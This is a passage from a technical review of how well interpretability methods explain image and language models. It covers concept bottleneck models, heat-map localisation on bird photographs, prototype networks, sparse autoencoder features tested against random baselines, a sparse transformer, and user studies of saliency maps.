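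The 84.3% shows that the concept values are much better than this suggests, although a model may be able to get part of that score without recognizing concepts in the image. A model that always gave its highest value to "black eyes" would be right about most birds. Aysel and colleagues prefer to rank concepts by contribution because the values alone do not determine the class, and that seems right for a list of reasons. But a missing concept can be a good reason. Suppose "white throat" has a value of −2 and a weight of −1.5 for the redstart class, while "black throat" has a value of 1.2 and a weight of 2. The contributions are 3 and 2.4, so "white throat" comes first because the bird doesn't have one. The reason would be sound, but the display should have read "no white throat". A missing concept can also come first because a large weight multiplies a small positive value, and then the explanation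 is wrong. Reporting the sign of each value would distinguish these cases.

A newer method has a similar weakness. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains the answers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It scores each concept by multiplying how strongly the image activates it by how strongly the class name does. For a photograph of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was in it. Both are associated with the word "sea", and the multiplication lets an association with the class name make up for weak evidence in the image.

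### From a late layer to the photograph

The post-hoc model averages each filter's grid of activations over all positions before it computes the concept values, which discards the locations. To recover them, Aysel and colleagues apply the concept vector at every position before the averaging:

$$F_j(p) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\, E_k(p)$$

where $E_k(p)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$ and $d$ is the number of filters. The average of $F_j$ over all positions is $u_j / d$, so the map divides the concept's value exactly among the positions of the grid. Up to this point the method is faithful.

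The grid is small, though. A ResNet-18 typically turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 7 × 7 positions. Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, as it does for Grad-CAM, so each position ends up over a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels. A viewer naturally assumes that the number at a position describes the patch under it, but it can depend on a much larger area, called the receptive field. If layer $i$ has filters of width $w_i$ that move $s_i$ steps at a time, the receptive field after $n$ layers has the width

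$$r = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - 1) \prod_{m<i} s_m$$

After four layers with filters of width 3 and steps of 2, each position has a receptive field 1 + 2(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 pixels wide, although neighbouring positions are only 16 pixels apart. In a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, the receptive field covers most or all of the image.

A network's layers can move information far from where it started in the image. Suppose four patches in a row show a bird's head, breast, wing and tail, and each layer replaces a patch's number with that of its left neighbour. After two layers, the head's number is in the wing's position, so the heat map highlights the wing. Real networks are less extreme, but a model that averages over all positions computes the same concept value wherever the information is, so training does little to keep the information in place.

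### Is the map in the right place?

CUB marks the centre of body parts such as the beak, throat and leg. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 parts and checked whether the part's centre $p_j$ fell in the brightest region $\Omega_j$ of the concept's map:

$$\text{location}_l = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[p_j \in \Omega_j]$$

The sum runs over the $l$ top-ranked concepts. They set the size of $\Omega_j$ to a twelfth, a quarter or half of the image. A region placed at random would contain any given point as often as its share of the area, which gives a simple baseline. The results for the single top concept are:

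| Size of the brightest region | Expected from area alone | Ranked by contribution | Ranked by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| One quarter | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| One half | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

The maps are only slightly better than random regions. Even when the region covered half the image, it missed the body part 41% of the time. A map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

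The formula also counts concepts that the bird lacks, and it isn't clear where the map for a white throat should be bright if the bird doesn't have one. But this can't be the main problem, because when concepts are ranked by value, the top one is present 84.3% of the time and the location score hardly improves.

The baseline from area is probably too easy to beat. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, so a fixed map that was bright in the middle of every photograph might also beat it. If the bird filled a third of the picture and the brightest twelfth of the picture fell on a random part of the bird, it would contain the right body part a quarter of the time, compared with 13.3% for the actual maps. A fairer baseline would be the map for a different concept on the same bird, which would show whether the "grey leg" map highlights the leg more often than the "blue crown" map does.

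Ozdemir and colleagues report a much higher figure for their own maps. For "a blue-gray body", the brightest point fell on the bird in 96.7% of photographs of indigo buntings, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which these birds don't have. But this is one concept tested on one species, and the concept covers the bird's body, so a map for "bird" might score just as high.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, cropped the CUB photographs to the bird and made heat maps with Grad-CAM++. They drew a box of 90 × 90 pixels around the brightest point of each map and counted a hit if the box contained the body part. Such a box covers about 16% of an image 224 pixels wide. Across eight networks, the standard concept bottleneck model scored between 11.7% and 26.2%. The post-hoc version did clearly better on the five convolutional networks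 (34.1% to 46.4%), but on the three transformers it scored about the same as the standard model (10.7% to 16.2%, compared with 11.7% to 13.7%). These scores depend on Grad-CAM++ as well as on the models.

### Labels for a species and labels for a photograph

Some of the trouble may come from the training labels. Most concept bottleneck models train on a processed version of CUB that gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). If most photographs of a species show grey legs, the label is "grey legs" even for a bird whose legs are hidden in the grass. These labels match the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

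A model that recognises the species can therefore get every concept label right without detecting any of the concepts. Standard models reach about 95% concept accuracy on the species labels, but a model that perfectly reproduced each photograph's annotations would score only 82%. The annotations contain some errors, since only one person labelled each photograph, but the 95% score is hard to explain unless the models also use cues to the species.

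To find out where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues built concept models with BagNets, networks whose final positions each depend on a small patch of known size. They then trained a linear classifier to name the species from the concept scores alone:

| Network | Patch that each position depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
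| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, the best classifier given the human annotations of each photograph correctly identified the species 37.5% of the time. ResNet50's concept scores therefore contain far more information about the species than the annotated concepts do, and most of this extra information disappears when each score can depend on only one small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may differ in more than patch size. Very small patches also lose shapes and patterns that are legitimately part of a concept.

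BagNets also remove the uncertainty about enlarged maps, because nothing outside a patch can affect its activation. Saralajew and colleagues trained one BagNet-33 model on the species labels and another on the annotations of individual photographs. For correctly predicted concepts, they measured how often the highest activation was within about 34 pixels of the right body part in 224 × 224 pixel images. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image.

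| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All concepts | 42% | 48% |

With species labels, the model relied mostly on the head, the part that best distinguishes species, to predict body, wing and tail concepts. With labels for each photograph, localisation improved for every part except the head, where the earlier model may have had an advantage because it relied on the head for other concepts too. Localisation of tails and legs remained poor.

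Saralajew and colleagues also ran a test close to the fairer comparison suggested above. They took pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether the highest activation was closer to the right part than to the other one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model trained on species labels scored 51.9%, and the model trained on labels for individual photographs scored 56.9%. Better labels therefore help, but the second model's highest activation is still often closer to the wrong part.

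### Explaining by pointing to a similar patch

Prototype networks explain an answer with examples instead of names: this part of the bird looks like that part of a bird in the training set. The best-known one is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018). It learns a set of vectors called prototypes, ten per species in a typical setup, and compares each with every position of a late layer. If $\delta$ is the distance between a prototype and the representation at a position, the similarity is

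$$s = \log \frac{\delta + 1}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the class from these numbers. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the representation of the closest patch from a training image of that species, so that people can look at it. To show where the match is, it enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the top 10%.

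The prototypes take part in the computation, which is an advantage over explanations constructed afterwards. *This Looks Like That* also reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally share one semantic concept, and illustrates this with albatross heads, yellow wing stripes and gulls' feet. These are again top-activating examples, so they don't show what each prototype responds to more weakly.

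#### Does the network's similarity match ours?

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that such an explanation makes sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested whether patches the network rates as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, to make the network match a prototype to a different part of the image. The noise could make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the real head had before the change, while the network still named the right species. In tests on 200 images per network, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of images for a ResNet-18 and 93.0% for a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced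 these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34. Noise designed to mislead can fool almost any network, so we can learn little from this experiment about explanations of ordinary photographs.

The other experiment is more worrying because the problem it shows could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half the species, as if the photographs had come from two sources. People barely notice the difference. The ResNet-18 version was 80.2% accurate when the test images were compressed in the same way as the training images, but only 44.8% accurate when none of them were compressed. In the researchers' examples, the similarity to the strongest prototype also dropped sharply without compression. The explanation for a compressed photograph showed two sensible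 patches of bird side by side, with no sign that the match depended on compression. A box can therefore be in the right place while the network relies on something other than what people see there. Compressing random images during training largely removed the gap in accuracy.

#### Pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a match depends on pixels outside the explanation. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the strongest match, left the pixels inside its box unchanged, and altered the rest of the image to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, its strength would not change.

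They also proposed a repair with two parts. During training, the network processes each image a second time with everything outside the brightest region blacked out, and a penalty applies if the prototype's similarity map changes. In addition, the researchers cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. These are the results before and after the repair, using the best variant for each network:

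| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 76.4% → 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 81.6% → 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% |

(The shift is one minus the intersection over union of the old and new boxes.)

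In the original ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could remove almost a quarter of the similarity, though this is a worst case because the researchers searched for the most damaging changes. The repair works well for ProtoPNet but hardly at all for ProtoPool. It does not reduce accuracy here, and the best variant for TesNet used only the random rectangles, which add almost nothing to the training time. But the repair only makes the box a more accurate guide to which pixels matter, so a network that matched compression artefacts inside the box could still pass this test.

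### Missing concept, correlated cue or poor map?

If the map for "grey forehead" is bright on a bird's belly, the map may be inaccurate, and the network may use the forehead after all. Or the map may be accurate, and the score may depend on a kind of belly that often occurs with grey foreheads. The network may also have no representation of grey foreheads. Aysel and colleagues' location scores can't distinguish these explanations, and they themselves call it debatable whether their maps capture a concept's location.

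Covering parts of the image can help:

| Covering the forehead | Covering the bright region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Little change | The map is poor |
| Little change | Score falls | The map is right, and the score depends on another cue |
| Score falls | Score falls | The score depends on both |
| Little change | Little change | Either region is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

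Huang and colleagues give an example with this same concept, in which Grad-CAM highlighted the underside of the bird. Removing the head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%. The network barely used this bird's forehead, so the map was at least correct in not highlighting it.

The same kind of test helps judge Huang and colleagues' own model, which computes concepts from prototypes and scored between 42.4% and 70.5% on their location test. Some of its lead over older models could come from better maps, since it produces its own instead of using Grad-CAM++. Its training also pushes concepts about the same body part towards the same place and concepts about different parts apart, which is close to what the location test measures. But when the researchers blacked out the relevant body part, concept accuracy fell much more than it did for a version without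 these additions. That result doesn't depend on any map, and it shows that the full model's predictions rely more on the right part.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts in images given to a concept embedding model, a variant that passes a list of numbers for each concept to the classifier instead of a single score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Blurring the relevant part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the blur was strong enough to affect the network, but the concept scores depended little on the parts they were named after.

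Despite these results, a network may still represent the concept, because another direction in the same layer might capture it. The network might also have been able to learn the concept from different labels. The two BagNet models had the same architecture and the same photographs, and changing only the labels raised the share of body concepts found in the right place from 18% to 46%. The first model was trained on species labels, which didn't require it to distinguish a bird's belly from its head.

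## Do sparse autoencoder features pass the same tests?

If a network has no unit that matches a concept, another direction in the same layer may still match it. To find that direction with a probe, a researcher has to know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions in a layer without concept labels. Researchers call these directions features and name each one afterwards, usually from its top-activating examples.

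### More concepts than neurons

The motivation is an idea called superposition, which Shi and colleagues define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents dogs, buses and birds by three arrows in a plane, at 120° to one another:

$$f_{\text{dog}} = (1,\; 0), \qquad f_{\text{bus}} = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad f_{\text{bird}} = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$$

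Each arrow matches a concept, but neither neuron does. The first neuron, for example, has the same activation for a bus as for a bird. The representation of a dog, (1, 0), lies at distances of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three arrows, and setting negative values to zero leaves only "dog". A dog and a bus together give (0.5, 0.87), with distances of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts are still recognisable, at half strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel and nothing is left. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things a person could write about.

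### Training for reconstruction and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder turns a representation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when each feature is active. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

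$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. In the plane, a feature along the bus arrow can rebuild the bus with a total activation of 1, whereas features along the two axes would need 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the concept's own direction. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ highest activations, a rule called TopK. In practice, the number of features is large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 dimensions.

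The same penalty can also make a good feature miss some cases. Suppose one feature is active on words that begin with S and another on the word "short". Both are active on "short", for a total activation of 2. If the direction of the "short" feature also includes the part for S, that feature can rebuild the representation alone, with a total of 1. The penalty favors the lower total, so the S feature becomes inactive on "short". Shi and colleagues describe this case in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature that otherwise tracked words beginning with S quite well (an F1 score of 0.81) was inactive on "short". Its top-activating examples all begin with S, so they don't show that it misses "short".

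The TopK rule creates another kind of gap. If $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, a slight rewording of the text can swap the second and third. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In their largest autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, features active on at least half of all inputs stayed active 96% of the time, but those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs did so only 59% of the time. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features from 65% to 50% on average, even though reconstruction improved. Some rare features may track wording rather than meaning, and those should switch off when the wording changes. But how often features dropped out also depended heavily on their distance from the cutoff, from 94% of the time for the closest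 to less than 1% for the farthest.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for tens of thousands of features, so researchers automate the labelling. A language model reads the passages that most activate a feature and writes a short description. Then a language model given only the description predicts where the feature is active in other text. In one version, detection, it picks out the passages that contain an activating word. In another, fuzzing, it gets passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI, which released an open-source pipeline for this, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the model's explanations were similar to those written by people.

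Korznikov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. They tested each description on 50 other passages that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 that don't. The score is the share of passages classified correctly, and guessing scores 0.5. This is a better test than looking at the top examples because it includes weak activations and passages that don't activate the feature.

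A label that is too broad can still score well. Half of the test passages activate the feature, but hardly any passages in ordinary text do, so the score hides errors much as balanced accuracy did for the airplane unit. If a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, a description that fits 90% of the activating passages and 10% of the others scores 0.90, but P(active | concept) in ordinary text is below 1%.

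A low score is ambiguous too, because a clear feature may have a bad description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that it is hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised baseline that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of several random versions of each model. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token, and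 randomised the other weights. A third was the model before training. For each autoencoder they scored 100 randomly chosen features by fuzzing.

In many settings, the scores for the random transformers were close to those for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. So a high average score alone is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the transformer learned.

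#### How structure in text survives random weights

Where does the structure come from, if not from training? Take the three arrows again and multiply them by arbitrary weights, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(2x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$. The dog arrow moves to (2, 0), the bus arrow to (−0.13, 0.87) and the bird arrow to (−1.87, −0.87). There are still three distinct directions, one per concept. In general, if the input is a sparse combination $x = Dz$ of directions in $D$, then a random layer gives

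$$W x = (W D)\, z$$

which has the same sparse list $z$ and merely new directions. Real layers also set some values to zero. In Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random layers of this kind preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The simplest such structure in text is the vocabulary. Even a random network gives the word "file" the same input vector every time, so its later activations for "file" are similar and an autoencoder can learn a feature for them. A control by Heap and colleagues supports this account. When they removed this consistency by giving the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

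#### The replies

Several researchers replied that the scoring is at fault. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that features for a single token are the easiest to label, since "active on this token" is a simple rule for making predictions. The same commenter quoted Anthropic's first work on sparse autoencoders, from 2023, which had already included a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of the features found in that transformer responded to a single token, and Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of most of the rest.

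Heap and colleagues' data support this objection. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. They say explicitly that they do not claim autoencoders find only what a random transformer contains. The objection therefore explains their result but does not refute it, because the average score counts a feature for "file" and a feature for sarcasm equally, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell which kind produced it.

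Other tests easily separate trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on transformers trained to continue chess games, where researchers can check features against the known position on the board. On one measure of how well features classify facts about the board, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 on trained transformers and 0.11 on a random one. On rebuilding the whole board from the features, they scored 0.85 and 0.01. Linear probes on the trained transformer scored 0.98 on both tasks, so the autoencoders missed much of the information about the board. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the original dimensions of three language models, without autoencoders. With random weights, two of the models had none of 175 candidate features above the cutoff, and the third had 11. The scores were 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to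 0.84 with trained weights.

### Known features and frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. They counted a true direction as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

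When some directions were much more common than others, as is usual in practice, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Frequency accounts for part of the gap between variance explained and directions recovered. The most common 8% of directions made up about 55% of all occurrences in this data, so an autoencoder could explain much of the variance without recovering the rest.

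Frequency can't explain the second result. When all directions were equally common, three types of autoencoder still explained about 67% of the variance, but one recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can therefore achieve a good reconstruction whether it recovers nearly all the directions or almost none. The artificial directions were independent of one another, unlike concepts in text, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language models.

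#### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, they fixed the decoder's directions at random. In the second, they let those directions move only while their cosine similarity to the random start stayed above 0.8. In the third, they fixed the encoder at random. They trained the rest of each autoencoder normally.

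Besides the labelling score, they used two tests from an existing benchmark. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature. Causal editing changes features so that a statement about Paris comes out as if Paris were in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. These are the results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

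| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the labelling score, the best baseline reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

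The claim about the scores is well supported, but "match" is too strong. Each headline comparison uses whichever baseline scored best on that measure, and no single baseline in the table comes close to full training on every measure. Across all layers and models tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Shi and colleagues add that causal editing is informative only in the layer shown here, because scores in the other two were all close to 0.5, with or without training.

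The baselines are also less random than they sound. A labelling score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. If only the decoder is random, training can still make a feature respond to a real concept. The random encoder is therefore the baseline that directly tests the labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even that result is similar to the one for random directions in BERT, whose top sentences also had clear themes.

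A cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't fix a direction either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given concept's direction lies within reach of any random start. But a feature can move part of the way toward it. If $r$ is the feature's random start and $f$ is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

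The benchmark has problems that no choice of baseline can fix. Chanin audited the standard suite of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found that two should not be used at all and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data, one of those two tests ranked a dictionary of true features with exactly correct activations below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

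### Autoencoders for images

In Zhou and colleagues' pilot on DINOv3, more autoencoder features than neurons had a clear theme. In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three types of autoencoder on patches of photographs, using three image models and three datasets.

To score features with a language model, they had to turn images into text. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model read the captions for five of a feature's ten most activating images, along with the activations, and proposed a concept. It then predicted the activations for the other five and for five random images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 0 is chance. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results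 were:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active on a patch | Variance explained | Labelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

Here, too, excellent reconstruction is little evidence that anyone can name the features. One TopK autoencoder explained 95% of the variance but had a labelling score of 0.02. Other common measures of quality mostly didn't correlate with the labelling score or with one another.

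The low scores may reflect the captions rather than the features, because the captions discard much of what is in a square and most of the resulting labels were generic. The first two types also kept so many features active that they were hardly sparse, and the one sparse type scored highest. The captions do carry relevant information, though, since shuffling them lowered one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the survey covered only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

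Korznikov and colleagues visually compared features from trained and random autoencoders on the image model CLIP. For rarely active features, they displayed images from four levels of activation, not only the highest. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but in the other two, many were ambiguous.

### Features that support targeted changes

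Switching features off can test their labels in a way that a prediction score can't. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell two professions apart, using biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They identified 67 features in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier's answers. A person looked at what each feature responded to and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On test data without the link to gender, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random features left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised it from 18.2% to 50.0%, and switching off random features again made no difference.

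This is the best evidence here that the interpretations mean something, because a person chose which features to remove by interpreting them, and removing them worked. However, it covers only one task and one cue, and the person knew what the cue was. Random directions also fail another test of this kind. In a task where GPT-2 must predict who receives something in a sentence, a few features from an autoencoder with a random decoder gave much less control over the answer than a few from trained autoencoders.

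Sparse autoencoder features do less well in broader comparisons. On a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a given concept appear in a model's output, scored from 0 to 2, they averaged 0.165. A simple difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and just asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The features scored low partly because they were chosen by their automatic labels. Other researchers got much better results by using labelled examples to choose features, though prompting still scored higher. A feature that can steer the output may well exist even when its label doesn't help researchers find it.

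### A transformer built with sparse activation

Instead of adding a sparse autoencoder to a finished network, one can make the network itself sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in October 2026 with a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has a block of 8,192 neurons, and for every token only the eight with the highest activations stay on:

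$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}\big(\max(0,\; V_{\text{in}}\, x)\big)$$

They labelled 100 random neurons with GPT-4o-mini and tested each description on ten passages that activate the neuron and ten that don't:

| Network | Labelling score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
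| Dense, equally many neurons | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

The comparison is informative because the data and labelling procedure were the same throughout. Sparse activation made neurons much easier to describe, while adding neurons alone did not. The labels also describe the network's own neurons, not features that a second network might have introduced.

But 0.866 can't show that the neurons stand for concepts the network learned. Autoencoders with random parts reached about the same figure in a similar test, and random transformers can score well through features for single tokens. An untrained sparse network could also score well. A rule that keeps only eight of 8,192 neurons would assign each token its own small set, and a label like "active on the word *for*" would make it easy to predict when those neurons are active. The right control is an untrained copy with the same rule. Most of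 the 0.866 would be due to learning if the copy scored 0.6, but to sparsity if it scored 0.8.

The better evidence comes from interventions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gave "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were switched off, and 20% when only those 11 were switched off. Several of the 11 respond to single words such as "for", but one seems to respond to hunger. Forcing that neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

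The sparse transformer also makes it possible to check autoencoder features against known directions on real text, since each neuron adds a known direction to the layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. On average, the closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.465 to a neuron's true direction. Random directions would get about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something about the neurons but mostly had not recovered their directions. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, reached 0.709.

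## What do people learn about a network from the examples they are shown?

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an example even if it reflects the network accurately. To find out how often this happens, researchers choose a question about a network that they can already answer, then ask people to answer it from the examples. A low score could mean that the examples were poor or that people misread them, but in both cases the examples failed to inform people about the network.

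### Heat maps and the network's answers

The researchers who introduced TCAV ran a test of this kind on their networks for captioned photographs. They had already estimated how much each network relied on the picture and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at sets of four images with their saliency maps, then rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each worker did six tasks, for 300 in total, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 58%. Workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

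Saliency maps did somewhat better in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar training images and the network's answers for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those images. This half predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other half (p = 0.045).

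Even the better figure is low, given that always answering "yes" would have scored 71.4%. The network labelled 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, 4 of them wrongly. Participants could not have known this, and they mostly expected the network to be right. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

The maps had a larger effect on what people believed the network used. When participants listed the features they thought mattered, 83.9% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Maps may therefore lead people to overlook properties of the whole photograph, such as its brightness, even when the network depends on them. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose their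 12 examples for similarity to the new photograph, and they say that how to choose representative examples is under-explored.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with another kind of example, the three training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the new image. They showed 320 people a photograph, the network's label for it and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heat map or the three training images. These were the shares of correct answers:

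| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

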